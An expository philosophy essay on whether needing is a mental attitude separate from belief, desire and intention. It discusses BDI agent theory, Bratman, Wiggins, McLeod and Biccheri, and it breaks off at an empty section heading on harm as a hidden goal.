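# Are needs a distinct mental attitude, separate from beliefs, desires and intentions?

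## What would make need an attitude of its own?

In the philosophy of mind, an attitude is a kind of mental state defined by the stance someone takes towards what the state represents. Believing that it is raining, fearing that it is raining and being glad that it is raining are three attitudes to the same thing. The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model explains an agent's actions by three attitudes: beliefs inform the agent, desires motivate it and intentions commit it to a course of action. Everyday explanations of action also mention needs. Philosophers, psychologists and designers of information systems disagree about whether needing something is a fourth attitude, a kind of goal built from the other three, or not a mental state at all.

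A woman on a long drive home needs a driving licence, because the law requires one, and food, because she hasn't eaten since the morning. She also wants a cigarette, though if a passenger asked, she would probably say she needed one. She believes there is a service station ten miles ahead, desires a meal, and intends to pull in. These are clearly mental states, but it is much less clear whether her need for the meal is another one or only a fact about her body. The licence raises the same doubt, since she may not have thought about it for years. And if "I need a cigarette" is just how people talk when they want one badly, then perhaps every need that anyone feels is really a strong desire.

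### The need and the thing needed

The content of a mental state is what it represents. The driver can believe that she is having lunch, want to have lunch or intend to have lunch, and the content is the same each time. A state can have content even when nothing in the world matches it. *Needs and Intentionality* (Biccheri, Ferrario and Porello, 2020), which makes the main proposal for treating need as an attitude, gives the example of a woman who fears the bogeyman. Her fear has content even though the bogeyman does not exist.

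A satisfier is the thing, event or condition that meets a need. In *Development and Human Needs*, the economist Manfred Max-Neef and his co-authors, Elizalde and Hopenhayn, stress the distinction between needs and satisfiers, which they complain most writing on human needs overlooks or leaves unstated. They count nine fundamental needs, among them subsistence, protection, affection, understanding and freedom. Food and shelter are not on the list because they are satisfiers of the need for subsistence, just as schooling and meditation are satisfiers of the need for understanding. A need may have several satisfiers, and a satisfier may serve several needs. For example, a mother who breastfeeds her baby meets its needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity at once, which a more mechanical way of feeding it would not do. Max-Neef and colleagues also claim that the fundamental needs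 are the same in every culture and period, and that only the satisfiers change.

On that scheme, "the driver needs food" already names a satisfier. For Biccheri and colleagues, eating can be the content of her need, and the satisfier is a particular event, such as this meal at this service station. They hold that satisfiers are always events or states. A traveller, for example, needs to be able to take a train, not merely for the train to exist. The two schemes differ over how general a description of the need should be, but this hardly matters for the question of attitudes, because the driver's need is distinct from what would satisfy it however generally the need is described.

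The noun "need" can obscure the question of whether there is an attitude of needing, because it can refer to the thing needed. A list of "basic needs" typically includes water, food and housing, and anyone could write one without answering that question.

### Belief, desire and intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the theory behind BDI in the 1980s as an account of human practical reasoning, and computer scientists then turned it into a design for software. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff explain what each attitude is for by describing a system that manages aircraft arriving at an airport. The system's beliefs are its information about wind, runways and other traffic, which it must keep updating because no single reading covers the whole sky. Its desires are its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while getting as many aircraft as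 possible through the runway. It may be unable to achieve them all.

With unlimited time, the system could compute the best action at every moment and would need nothing more. But the wind changes while it computes. Recalculating at every step would use up the time it had for acting, and without any recalculation it would carry on with a plan that no longer suited the weather. So Rao and Georgeff give the system intentions, a record of the course of action it has currently chosen, which it keeps to unless something significant changes.

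They argued that a system in this position requires all three attitudes, but not that three are enough. They mention that sociologists, and researchers on systems of many agents, had questioned whether three are enough. Later work has nonetheless kept to three. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology in the computer-science sense, a formal vocabulary for the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. Among other things, it must be possible to use this vocabulary to identify which mental states an agent holds, and the only candidates are beliefs, desires and intentions.

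Desires can conflict without anything having gone wrong. The driver wants lunch and wants to be home by six, and she may not manage both. A goal is what she has after choosing: Biccheri and colleagues take over from the psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi the idea that a goal is a desire which the agent has selected for pursuit, at a certain time, from among desires that may conflict. (Whether an agent can select a need in the same way, without first desiring the thing, is part of what is in dispute.)

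An intention adds commitment to the choice. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, give the example of someone who desires in autumn to visit Paris the next spring. If the desire matters enough to him and he believes the trip is feasible, he forms an intention to go, which is at first a very rough plan. Over the following months he picks a weekend, chooses the train over the plane, books a room, settles on the seven o'clock train, and decides to take the metro to the station. He gives up the intention only when he has made the trip, comes to believe that he cannot make it, or drops some larger intention that the trip was meant to serve.

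That last condition depends on the difference between end goals and instrumental goals. An agent pursues an end goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because reaching it helps to bring about another goal. If the driver wants to be at home for its own sake, being at home is an end goal, and filling the tank is an instrumental goal that she would drop at once if a friend offered her a lift. The type of goal depends on why the agent pursues it, so driving is an end goal for someone who drives for pleasure but an instrumental goal for a commuter who drives only to get to work.

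### What people mean when they say "need"

The suggestion to add need to these attitudes came out of record-keeping in public offices. In *An Analysis of the Notion of Need for the Representation of Public Services* (2019), Biccheri and Ferrario wanted to describe services by the needs they serve. They found a gap between the needs that citizens report and those that an administration attributes to them, which they put down partly to the ambiguity of the word "need". To offer a new mother a child benefit before she asks for it, an office has to record that she needs it, so it has to decide what sort of entry a need is. They adopted the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework because its theory was well established and working software already existed for it. Their paper with Porello a year later went further and listed need as a mental state separate from belief, desire and intention.

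That later paper distinguishes three common uses of the word, and each has an example from ordinary life.

1. A means that would do. A traveller at the airport needs a bus, a train or a shuttle to get to the city centre, and any of them will serve.
2. A precondition that one cannot do without. A person needs a driving licence to drive on public roads, and there is no lawful way round it.
3. A basic condition whose absence does harm. People need food.

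The difference between the bus and the licence shows in how people talk. "I need to do this, that or the other to get there" suggests things that would help, whereas "I need to do this to get there" implies that the speaker can't get there otherwise. Both sentences have the form "A needs X for P", where P is a goal. "Maria needs food" states no goal, although some philosophers maintain that it is short for something like "Maria needs food to avoid harm".

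Biccheri and colleagues caution that this list sorts the things people need, and so does not yet define a need. Someone could accept all three senses and still deny that there is a distinct attitude of needing. She could say that the traveller has a desire to reach the city and some beliefs about transport, that the licence is a legal requirement, and that hunger is a bodily condition that causes a desire to eat.

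The driver's need for a cigarette does not fit comfortably anywhere on the list. Biccheri and Ferrario, reporting the philosopher Stephen McLeod's view, distinguish the need to smoke from vital needs such as those for food and water. A person cannot disown a vital need, because it is part of her biological constitution. She can refuse to eat, but the refusal will harm her. Yet a craving for nicotine can be as pressing as hunger, and may well mask it for an hour or two, so the strength of the feeling is a poor guide to which sense of "need" applies. Anyone who believes in an attitude of need must therefore decide whether cravings are instances of it. If they are, the attitude begins to look like strong desire. If they are not, it has to differ from craving in some way other than how it feels.

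### How Bratman made the case for intention

Whether to admit a new attitude has been argued once before in BDI, over intention. The older view recognised only belief and desire, and held that intention consisted of these two. Suppose a man raises his arm to hail a cab. On this view, his intention is just his desire for a cab and his belief that raising his arm will get him one, which together cause the movement.

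Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), which summarises his earlier book, begins with intentions for the future. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He has not acted yet, so there is no bodily movement to explain, and he asks what role the intention plays in the meantime.

For one thing, an intention commits a person to act. Even his strongest desire may leave him undecided when the time comes. But if he intends to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes Michael Bratman's phrase for such attitudes, "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", where a pro-attitude is any state that favours an action.

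Bratman also argues from the stability of intentions. Suppose a man has decided on the theatre over a piano concert, and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might switch to the concert. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements, and the gain from switching may not make up for this. Bratman argues that it can then be reasonable to go in, even though someone with the same desires and beliefs who was choosing from scratch would reasonably have gone to the concert. This seems to be the most telling step in the argument, because the prior intention changes what it is reasonable to do while the desires and beliefs stay the same.

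An intention also controls further planning. Because he intends to fly on Sunday, he has to work out how to reach the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing it with anything else. His earlier intentions have limited his options to a cab and a bus, and only then do his desires for speed and economy help him choose.

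Intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with one another to play this role. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) observes that he can rationally desire both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he cannot do both. If he intended both, he would be open to criticism as irrational. He also observes that people who plan ahead sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that are equally attractive given their beliefs and desires.

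The argument is that agents who have limited time and must coordinate with other people need some function performed that ordinary desires and beliefs do not perform. It does not rely on finding a special feeling of intending through introspection.

Not everyone accepted the claim. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who gave the theory one of its first logical treatments, defined intention in terms of other attitudes. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising, given how strongly Bratman had opposed reduction. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent has an achievement goal when she prefers that something eventually be true and believes that it is false now. The goal is persistent if she will keep it until she believes either that it has come true or that it never will. A persistent goal is an intention if she also believes that she can bring it about by her own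 action. The definition of a persistent goal thus accounts for the stability of intention without a separate attitude of intending.

In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu (2013) argues that in human psychology, a desire joined to a belief about means is what moves people to act, so explaining how intentions control conduct requires nothing further. He divides the stability of intentions in two. People seldom reconsider any attitude without prompting, which he thinks needs no special explanation. They avoid forming plans that clash because of their beliefs about the future. For example, a man who is sure he will be in the library at noon cannot seriously plan to be elsewhere then, even if he doesn't yet want to go to the library. Sinhababu explains planning from ends to means by the way a desire turns attention to whatever might bring its object about.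 In his own example, Susie has resolved to leave Robert tonight, knowing exactly how he will plead and how blue his eyes are, but she changes her mind when he pleads. She has learned nothing new, but seeing him has strengthened a desire. Sinhababu doubts that Bratman can explain why some intentions give way like this while others hold.

Philosophers still dispute whether intention, the best-known addition to the list of attitudes, is a distinct attitude at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some have gone back to reducing it to desire and belief, and records Hugh McCann's complaint that Bratman's theory ends up with too many states resembling intention. The case for need is harder to make than the case for intention was, because a sceptic about need can appeal to intention as well as to the belief and desire that Sinhababu uses.

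### Four tests for need

Bratman's argument and the replies to it yield four tests that a proposed new attitude ought to face.

The first criterion is independence, or whether the state can occur without the other attitudes. Intention only partly meets this criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is a consensus that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense of being moved towards it. But an agent can have all the relevant desires and beliefs and still lack the intention, because they have not yet settled the matter. So a need state that always brought a desire with it might still be an attitude of its own. The case would be much weaker for a need state that was present whenever a suitable desire and belief were present.

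The next requirement is a distinct role in deliberation. Suppose that the driver's need for lunch only adds weight to stopping, against getting home by six. A strong desire for lunch would do the same. The need would have to shape her reasoning in some other way, perhaps by ruling out certain options before she compares any. But Bratman says that intentions rule out options in advance, so that role would not distinguish needs from intentions.

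Need seems to do better on the test of success conditions. A belief succeeds if it is true, and a desire succeeds if the thing desired comes about. If the driver wants a black coffee and gets one, her desire succeeds, whatever the coffee does for her. Her need for food is met only by something that nourishes her, whether or not she wanted it or believes it will help. So needing and wanting can succeed independently. But a fuel tank, which has no attitudes, can also lack what it requires. A critic may reply that the difference arises because the need is a condition of her body, in which case passing this test would be evidence that need is not an attitude at all.

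The remaining test is whether a separate attitude of need would explain something the driver does, or how she does it, that combinations of belief, desire and intention do not. Rejected desires can nag too, so it is not enough that her hunger keeps nagging after she has decided to drive past the service station. The convenience of "need" as a label for a combination of the other attitudes is not enough either. If that combination explains the behaviour equally well, simplicity favours leaving out the new attitude, which is how Sinhababu argues against intention. Evidence for a separate attitude would be a pair of cases with the same beliefs, desires and intentions but different states of need, where the behaviour differs with the need.

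## Can someone need a thing without any mental state about it?

A patient in a coma may need a drug that she has never heard of. She doesn't want it, has no beliefs about it and doesn't intend to take it. If needing were an attitude like belief or desire, some state of her mind would have to be about the drug, and it is hard to see which state that could be.

In *An Analysis of the Notion of Need*, Biccheri and Ferrario use coma patients to illustrate David Wiggins and Sira Dermen's point that a person can need something without desiring it, and desire something without needing it. Their other example is Paul, who has an iron deficiency that he can't feel and learns about only when his doctor tells him. Unlike the coma patients, Paul is awake and has plenty of beliefs, desires and plans. Before the appointment, none of them concerned iron, but he needed it as much then as he did afterwards.

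People also want things they don't need. Biccheri (2020), in *Needs as Mental Attitudes*, reports that the social theorists Len Doyal and Ian Gough distinguish needs from drives, the inner urges that some psychologists equate with needs. A man can have a drive to drink a lot of alcohol without needing any. The same man may need exercise or a diet but have no drive to pursue either.

These cases show that needing isn't a kind of desiring, but it could still be a separate attitude, as believing is. The coma patient and Paul therefore matter more than the drinker, because they have no attitude of any kind towards what they need.

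Someone who thinks need is an attitude might reply that attitudes can be dormant. The driver still believes that Paris is in France while she is asleep. Needs can be dormant too. In *Knowledge of Need*, McLeod (2011) calls a need dispositional if the person must satisfy it every so often, and occurrent if going without at this moment would harm her. A woman who has just woken from a full night's sleep still has a dispositional need for sleep. But the driver learned at some point that Paris is in France, and would say so if asked. Before his appointment, Paul would have denied needing iron, and he was doing nothing to get any. The only evidence that he had a hidden attitude of needing iron all along would be his blood test, and a shortage of iron explains the result without any such attitude.

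### The oyster and the rat poison

Wiggins also argues from logic, in a passage that Biccheri quotes. If a diner wants to eat a certain oyster, and that oyster happens to be the one that will kill him, it doesn't follow that he wants to eat the oyster that will kill him. Wiggins says the corresponding inference does hold for needs, so someone who needs a thing needs it however it is described.

- If A needs x, and x is the same thing as y, then A needs y.
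- If A wants x, and x is the same thing as y, A may still not want y.

He concludes that "need", unlike "want", is not evidently an intentional verb, meaning a verb for a state of mind that is about something. What a person wants depends partly on how she thinks of it, but in his view her needs depend on how the world is.

The oyster is not the best example, because "the oyster that will kill him" is a description, and descriptions can be read in two ways. In one sense the diner does want the oyster that will kill him, since that is the one he is reaching for, though he doesn't want it to be fatal. "Need" allows the same two readings. If a patient needs penicillin, and penicillin is the drug on the top shelf, then she needs the drug on the top shelf, but she doesn't need it to be on the top shelf. So the diner and the patient are more alike than Wiggins suggests.

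A case from the philosopher Graeme Forbes, which Biccheri also quotes, avoids the difficulty. A thirsty man believes that water quenches thirst and that H2O is a kind of rat poison. He may want some water but refuse some H2O. He still needs H2O, because water is H2O. "Water" and "H2O" are two names for the same substance, and neither is a description that can be read in two ways, so only the man's ignorance can explain why he wants one and not the other. That ignorance doesn't affect what he needs, so this version of the argument works.

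### "She needs a doctor"

Linguists have noticed, however, that "need" resembles "want" in other ways. If a woman kicked a doctor, there is a particular doctor she kicked, but she can need a doctor without needing a particular one, because any of them would do. She could even need one on an island where there are none. Verbs that behave like this are called "intensional", with an s. The term also covers verbs that don't allow one name for a thing to be swapped for another, as with "want" in the rat-poison case. "Intensional" is easily confused with "intentional", with a t, and this can lead people to conclude that needing a doctor is a state of mind about doctors.

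The linguist Friederike Moltmann, whose view Biccheri discusses, distinguishes intensional verbs from intentional ones. She classes "need", "buy", "sell" and "recognise" as intensional. On her account, intentional verbs such as "think of", "describe" and "imagine" refer to a mental act or a speech act directed towards something that may not exist. She thinks "want" can be either.

A standard account of "need" explains how someone can need a doctor without needing any particular one. Shaw (2024) illustrates it in *Needs as Causes* with Tom, who is dangerously dehydrated. "Tom needs to drink water" is true if, other things being equal, Tom drinks water in every accessible future in which he avoids harm. A future is accessible if it shares the world's history and laws of nature and nobody intervenes to change things. Similarly, some doctor treats the woman in every accessible future in which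 she avoids harm, but it may be Dr Patel in one and Dr Jones in another. This can be true even if nobody has thought about doctors.

The same goes for "the roses need a gardener". The sentence isn't about any particular gardener, and roses don't think about gardeners. So "need" does resemble "want", but the resemblance comes from the necessity that "need" expresses and is no evidence of an attitude. Wiggins would be wrong to claim that "need" behaves in every way like "kick". But the rat-poison case still supports him on the point that matters for his argument, that the truth of the sentence doesn't depend on how the person thinks of the thing.

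### Biccheri's reply

Biccheri doubts that tests on verbs can settle which states are mental. He follows the philosopher Tadeusz Ciecierski, who argues that attempts to define intentional verbs end up defining them as verbs for talking about intentional mental states. One would then have to know whether needing is a mental state before one could classify the verb. Biccheri also borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Tim Crane. If Luisa sees George Orwell, she sees Eric Blair, whether or not she knows they are the same man. So "see" allows the same swap as "need", yet most philosophers count seeing as a mental state that is about something.

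This is a good objection to treating the substitution argument as a proof, because a verb can pass Wiggins's test and still name something mental. But seeing requires a mind, whereas the coma patient seems to need her drug without having any mental state about it. The substitution argument is better taken as support for what her case already suggests.

Biccheri goes further and claims that "need" is an intentional verb when it concerns instrumental needs, which are needs for something as a means to a goal. He gives one example for each of three marks that philosophers commonly look for in states that are about something.

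John is on trial and needs Paul to testify, but somebody prevents Paul from appearing. John's need has its content whether or not Paul ever testifies, just as a belief has its content whether or not it is true. Carla has a degenerative disease and says she needs a divine miracle. If there are no miracles, her need is about something that doesn't exist. Lois, who doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, thinks she needs Superman to rescue her but doesn't think she needs Clark Kent.

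Needs that involve no thought can go unmet. Roses in a drought need rain that doesn't come, and a patient in a coma may need a cure that nobody has invented. McLeod holds that every need can go unmet, because a person can lack whatever she needs and still exist, if only briefly. Any need can therefore involve a gap between what is needed and what is available, whether or not the one in need has a mind.

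The Lois example does involve a mental state, but that state seems to be a belief. She *thinks* that she needs Superman, and beliefs depend on how the believer thinks of the person concerned. Biccheri adds that "Lois needs Clark Kent to be rescued from dangerous situations" seems false. Yet if Lois falls from a roof while Clark Kent is away for the weekend, nobody will catch her. She needs him there, even though she doesn't know it.

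The two halves of the reply are also in some tension, because if facts about verbs can't show that needing is not a mental state, sentences about John, Carla and Lois can't easily show that it is one.

### What plants need

McLeod rejects the view that needs are mental states for a simpler reason. Trees have needs but no mental lives, so having a need cannot consist in being in a mental state. He treats the claim that organisms without consciousness need things as common sense and does not defend it. He points out that such organisms vastly outnumber conscious ones.

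Not everyone agrees that plants lack minds. Linson and Calvo (2020) argue in *Zoocentrism in the Weeds* that plant research and related modelling now justify admitting plants to "the cognitive club". *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive* defends the intermediate view that plants sense their surroundings but never experience anything as an object distinct from themselves. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, expects a stalemate if settling the question requires agreement on what cognition is, because the rival theories have long conflicted.

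McLeod's argument probably holds even if plants have cognition. Suppose an oak does process information about light and water in a way that counts as cognition. It would still need magnesium, even if it couldn't detect whether the soil contained any. The question is whether needing a thing depends on having a mental state about that thing, and Paul, who certainly has a mind, needs iron without having any mental state about it.

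Several accounts of what needs are allow a person to need something without thinking about it. McLeod suggests that the needs of living things are akin to dispositions. Salt is soluble even while it is dry, and an organism needs water in the sense that it cannot survive unimpaired without it. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, analyses a need for something as a way in which the quality of one's life depends on having it. According to *Basic needs in normative contexts*, writers on ethics and politics use "need" for a relation between a being and its environment, not for an inner state such as a drive or an urge.

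They do have to distinguish needs from other kinds of necessity. A triangle must have three sides, but McLeod denies that it needs them, because only something that can perish or deteriorate has needs. Shaw gives the example of an official who decrees that the noise needs to be below 50 decibels. The decree is good English, but it would be odd to say that the noise *has a need* to be quieter. The official is stating a requirement about the noise, whereas "Tom needs to drink water" is about what Tom depends on.

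Needs can still depend on the mind. A lonely man may need a friend because of facts about human psychology, even if he sincerely insists that he is better off by himself. His need is then a fact about his mind, but not an attitude he has towards friendship.

### Thirst is a symptom

Many people would object that they feel some of their needs, and several philosophers have said the same. Dennis Stampe, for instance, thought that someone growing faint from lack of oxygen feels the need for it. McLeod calls this view the phenomenological thesis. He reports that he found philosophers who asserted it but none who argued for it, so he supplies three arguments for it and rejects each of them.

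One possible argument that people can feel all their needs is that needs are mental states and people can feel all their mental states, but trees have needs without having mental states. Another possible argument is that people talk of feeling needs, to which McLeod replies that everyday talk is often careless on such points. The last argument, a political one, is that if patients feel their needs, they are the best judges of them, and nobody can accuse a policy based on needs of paternalism. McLeod answers that this gives people a motive for wanting the thesis to be true, but no reason to believe it.

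McLeod's own argument against the thesis uses the example of Al, who sees a pub on a long country walk and says "I need a drink". McLeod distinguishes Al's thirst, his urge to drink, his belief that he needs a drink, and his need for one. These normally occur together, but they don't have to. If Al is taking a medicine that causes thirst, he may have the thirst and the urge without the need. If he also knows about the side effect, he won't have the belief either. A man with a stomach injury may need water but also need to avoid drinking, so his urge is to do something he needs to avoid.

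If Al feels pain, he is in pain, and if he feels thirsty, he is thirsty. But he can feel thirsty without needing a drink. McLeod compares the need to a disease and the thirst to its symptom.

If that is right, people have to rely on signs, or on somebody who knows, to find out what they need. A walker with recurrent knee pain can tell that something is wrong, but not whether she needs painkillers, exercises or an operation. Gardeners know that roses need water because they have seen, or heard from others, that roses don't flourish without it. From this they conclude that roses *cannot* flourish without it. McLeod defends this step as an inference to the best explanation of what the gardeners have seen.

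He admits that a person does not have to make the inference each time. Bea, who has lived with her condition for years, knows as soon as she feels short of breath that she needs oxygen. But she or a doctor first had to work out the connection.

All this is strong evidence that needs are not sensations. It is weaker evidence that they are not attitudes, because people sometimes have to infer their own attitudes too. A man may realise that he resents his brother only when a friend points out how he talks about him. McLeod accepts that some mental states may have no feel, but he has separate reasons for denying that needs are mental states. He relies on the example of trees, on Wiggins's argument, and on the grammatical point that "need", unlike "desire", cannot take a that-clause in proper English.

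The grammatical point doesn't seem to help him much, since "I want that…" is hardly English either, and wanting is a standard example of an attitude. Shaw also argues that the object of "need" usually stands for a whole proposition. "Tom needed some water tomorrow" makes sense, while "Tom drowned in some water tomorrow" doesn't. The first probably makes sense because "tomorrow" belongs to an unspoken clause, so the sentence means that Tom needed *to have* some water tomorrow. This gives only slight support to the view that need is an attitude, since "it is necessary that…" also takes a clause, and being necessary is not a state of mind.

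### A fact about the agent and a state of the agent

The most promising answer to all these arguments is that the word "need" is ambiguous. It can refer to the fact that Paul lacks iron and will suffer for it, or to the state of someone who is aware of needing something and acts on it. *Needs of the mind* finds the same ambiguity, between objective necessity and subjective yearning, throughout the history of the idea. Diderot's entry in the *Encyclopédie* defined a need as a disagreeable sentiment, a definition that Paul's shortage of iron does not meet.

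On this answer, the examples of the coma patient, the roses and the rat poison concern only the fact of needing something, and leave open whether there is also an attitude of needing. A staircase can be dangerous without anybody fearing it, and nobody takes unnoticed dangers as evidence that fear isn't an attitude. Similarly, there might be an attitude that relates to needs as fear relates to dangers, even though English uses the word "need" for both the fact and the attitude.

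Biccheri grants, however, that biological needs are not mental states. A starving man who thinks "I need some food" mentally represents getting food as a goal, but Biccheri says that the need doesn't depend on that representation and would exist even if the man were unable to form it. Some of the clearest examples of needs, such as those for food, water and iron, therefore turn out to be facts about the body. McLeod (2014), in *Absolute Biological Needs*, likewise describes such needs as independent of anyone's ends, goals and purposes.

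Biccheri treats instrumental needs as mental, and they do depend on having a goal, which is a mental state. In an example of McLeod's, someone who wants to be able to play an instrument needs to practise, and would not need to if she gave up the ambition. But suppose she is convinced that talent is enough. She still needs to practise, though she has no attitude of needing to. Her need depends on a mental state about playing, but not on one about practising. So instrumental needs can go unnoticed just as biological ones can, and for both kinds the fact of needing something is distinct from the mental state of needing it.

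The supposed attitude could then be present only when someone is aware of a need and it affects what she does. But several other states could already make up her state of mind in such cases. Al, on his walk, feels thirsty, has an urge to drink and believes that he needs a drink. Cristiano Castelfranchi's account of felt need similarly combines an unpleasant sensation with a belief about what is lacking. Fear seems to be more than the belief that something is dangerous, since people can believe a staircase is dangerous and climb it calmly. Anyone who wants to treat need the same way has to say what Al has besides the thirst, the urge and the belief.

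The fact that people say "Tom has a need" doesn't show that the need is something inside him. Shaw describes a theory of Moltmann's on which "Tom's need" does refer to an object, with a content that events can satisfy or fail to satisfy. But Moltmann calls it a modal object, and on Shaw's presentation its content comes from the clause "to drink water", with no appeal to what Tom thinks. McLeod denies that such objects exist, just as he denies that there are objects called abilities or necessities. He thinks "Tom has a need for water" is only a longer way of saying that Tom needs water.

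### Who can be wrong about a need

Public offices deal every day with the difference between having a need and being aware of it. Biccheri and Ferrario call a need self-attributed if a citizen expresses it in a request on her own behalf, and hetero-attributed if another citizen, an institution or the office itself ascribes it to her. They prefer "self-attributed" to "felt" because a citizen may attribute a need to herself because an expert told her about it, not because she felt anything. They avoid "actual" because they think it assumes a stronger realism than an office requires.

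In their main example, Maria, a single mother of two young children, is about to have heart surgery and expects to be in hospital for a month. She has just moved to the area and has no friends or relatives nearby who could look after the children, so she decides that she needs a social worker. She might be wrong because her stay turns out to be four days. Or she might be right that the children need looking after but wrong about the satisfier, thinking it takes a social worker when a neighbour she has never met would gladly have them.

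The official who interviews her can also be mistaken. He may misunderstand what she is asking for, and her file may then go to another office, which attributes a different need to her. But an official who turns her away because she doesn't meet the legal requirements hasn't necessarily misjudged what she needs.

Biccheri says that citizens usually know best what they are missing and offices usually know best how to supply it. But he notes that an office may be aware of a need when the person isn't, as with people with cognitive impairments and unaccompanied children. McLeod also accepts that people are normally the better authority on their everyday needs, but allows that a man's friend may know of a need the man doesn't. The friend who noticed the man's resentment of his brother was right only if something in the man's own mind confirmed it, whereas a blood test is enough to show that Paul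 needs iron.

Biccheri and Ferrario also describe a teacher who thinks a student is depressed and needs psychological help. She tells him so, and he comes to believe it and asks for help himself. The need began as other-attributed and is now self-attributed as well. They note that either sort of attribution could be wrong. The student has taken over the teacher's error if she mistook tiredness for depression. But if she is right, he needed help before he thought he did.

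This is awkward for Biccheri and Ferrario's own view that needs are mental attitudes. They describe the difference between the two kinds of attribution as a difference between first-person and third-person knowledge of mental states. But Paul's doctor learns nothing about his mind by finding that he needs iron. Biccheri and Ferrario could say that the attitude belongs to whoever attributes the need, so that the doctor has a goal for Paul's health and regards iron as the means to it. Every attributed need would then at least involve someone's mental attitude. Yet two doctors who disagree about whether Paul needs iron may have the same goal for him and disagree only about the state of his blood.

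## Is every need a need for some further goal?

Paul's doctors care about the iron in his blood because they want him to be healthy. If Paul stopped caring about his health and no doctor had ever heard of him, nobody would have that goal. Would he still need iron?

Instrumentalists about need hold that Paul needs iron only if it serves some goal, his own or somebody else's. On their view, "Paul needs iron" is short for "Paul needs iron for P", where P is that goal. Absolutists agree that many needs are like this, such as a traveller's need for a bus, but they think Paul needs iron whatever anyone's goals are. If instrumentalists are right, anyone who knows an agent's goals and what would achieve them can work out everything the agent needs. The belief-desire-intention model already includes goals, so a separate attitude of need would seem to add little to it.

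Although people often describe this as a dispute over whether "A needs X" is an abbreviation, McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, thinks the real disagreement lies elsewhere. He separates four claims that instrumentalists tend to make together:

1. Whenever A needs X, A needs it in order to do or achieve something.
2. Every true sentence of the form "A needs X" is short for one of the form "A needs X in order to F".
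3. F is always an end, a goal or a purpose.
4. Every need exists because of an end, a goal or a purpose, which may belong to the being with the need or to another.

An absolutist can accept that "A needs X" is short for "A needs X in order to Y", provided that Y can be an outcome nobody is aiming at. But she has to deny that every need exists because of a goal.

The philosopher Antony Flew defended instrumentalism by observing that it always makes sense to ask "What for?" when someone claims to need something. McLeod replies that the answer need not mention a goal. If Brown needs food for a party, the party is somebody's goal. But if Brown needs food to survive, that may only mean he cannot survive without eating, which is true whatever anyone is trying to do.

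McLeod adds that no desire makes oxygen necessary for breathing. An instrumentalist can accept this too. A ticket is necessary for travelling to Liverpool by train even if a man has no wish to go there, but then he doesn't need a ticket. So something can be necessary for an end without being a need. Instrumentalists say that only a goal can make it a need. Absolutists have to find something else that can, and David Wiggins suggests harm.

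### Wiggins's definition

In "Claims of Need", first published in 1985, Wiggins offers a definition of absolute need. Put in the third person, it is roughly this:

> A absolutely needs x if and only if, given how things actually are, A must have x if A is to avoid harm.

Wiggins and Sira Dermen give the example, quoted by Biccheri, of a thirty-five-year-old woman who needs calcium, where the harm is osteoporosis. Wiggins judges harm against an idea of well-being or flourishing. He admits that cultures differ over what counts as harm, though osteoporosis is a fairly uncontroversial case.

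Colton also distinguishes three times in the definition: when the person has the need, when she must have the thing, and when she would otherwise suffer harm. The woman needs calcium at thirty-five, has to take it in over the following years, and might not suffer fractures until she is seventy. If only harm within the next week counted, she probably wouldn't need calcium.

"Must" refers to a range of possible futures that share the actual past and the laws of nature, as in Shaw's account of Tom's need for water. Wiggins leaves out futures that are unrealistic given the present economy and technology, and futures in which people do morally unacceptable things. A future in which a pill restores bone overnight therefore doesn't count. If chemists began to sell such a pill, the woman might no longer need calcium, even though her body hadn't changed.

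So whatever the woman wants, she needs calcium if she consumes it in every realistic future in which her bones stay sound.

Applied strictly, though, Wiggins's definition gives an awkward result. Some people who get too little calcium never develop osteoporosis. If the woman avoids it without calcium in even one realistic future, then by this definition she doesn't need calcium. Colton makes the same objection with a bomb that has a 70% chance of going off. Anyone nearby needs to stay away from it, even though they might come to no harm if they didn't. He also imagines someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. A campfire would save her, and so would warm clothes or a dune buggy. She seems to need each of them, but she doesn't have any one of them in every future in which she survives.

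Colton proposes that a person needs something if having it would make her life from now on less unsatisfactory for a time, and better on the whole, than it would be without it. The second condition is there because some unpleasant things are worth going through. Skipping the dentist would make tomorrow less unpleasant, but nobody needs to skip the dentist if that would make the following months worse. For cases like the bomb, Colton has a further version that uses the expected quality of a person's life. His definitions avoid the awkward results, and like Wiggins's they mention no goals.

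### Money for a suit

Wiggins also argues that the word "need" has an instrumental and an absolute sense. His example, as McLeod reports it, is a man who says that he needs £200 to buy a suit. Suppose a friend tells him, "You don't need £200," meaning that he doesn't need the suit, not that it costs less. If "need" always meant "need for some purpose", the man could prove her wrong just by naming a purpose, such as looking smart at a party. Wiggins thinks he would then be deliberately misunderstanding her. To prove her wrong, he would have to show that he can't get on without the suit, or that his life will be blighted if he doesn't have it.

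On Wiggins's definition, the friend is probably right. In many realistic futures, the man wears his old jacket to the party and comes to no harm. The answer might be different if he had no other clothes fit for a job interview and would lose his home without the job. He could then need the suit absolutely, and he would also need the £200, because the other way to get a suit is to steal one and Wiggins excludes futures that involve unacceptable acts.

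But the conversation doesn't prove that "need" has two senses. The friend may mean that the man doesn't need a suit for anything important. In that case, both use the word in the same sense but have different purposes in mind. McLeod doesn't take a side on whether there are two senses, and he thinks absolutism doesn't depend on the claim. He is also uneasy about Wiggins's remark that the meaning of "need" in the absolute sense fixes the purpose, since this suggests that absolute needs have a purpose after all.

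### Is avoiding harm the hidden goal?

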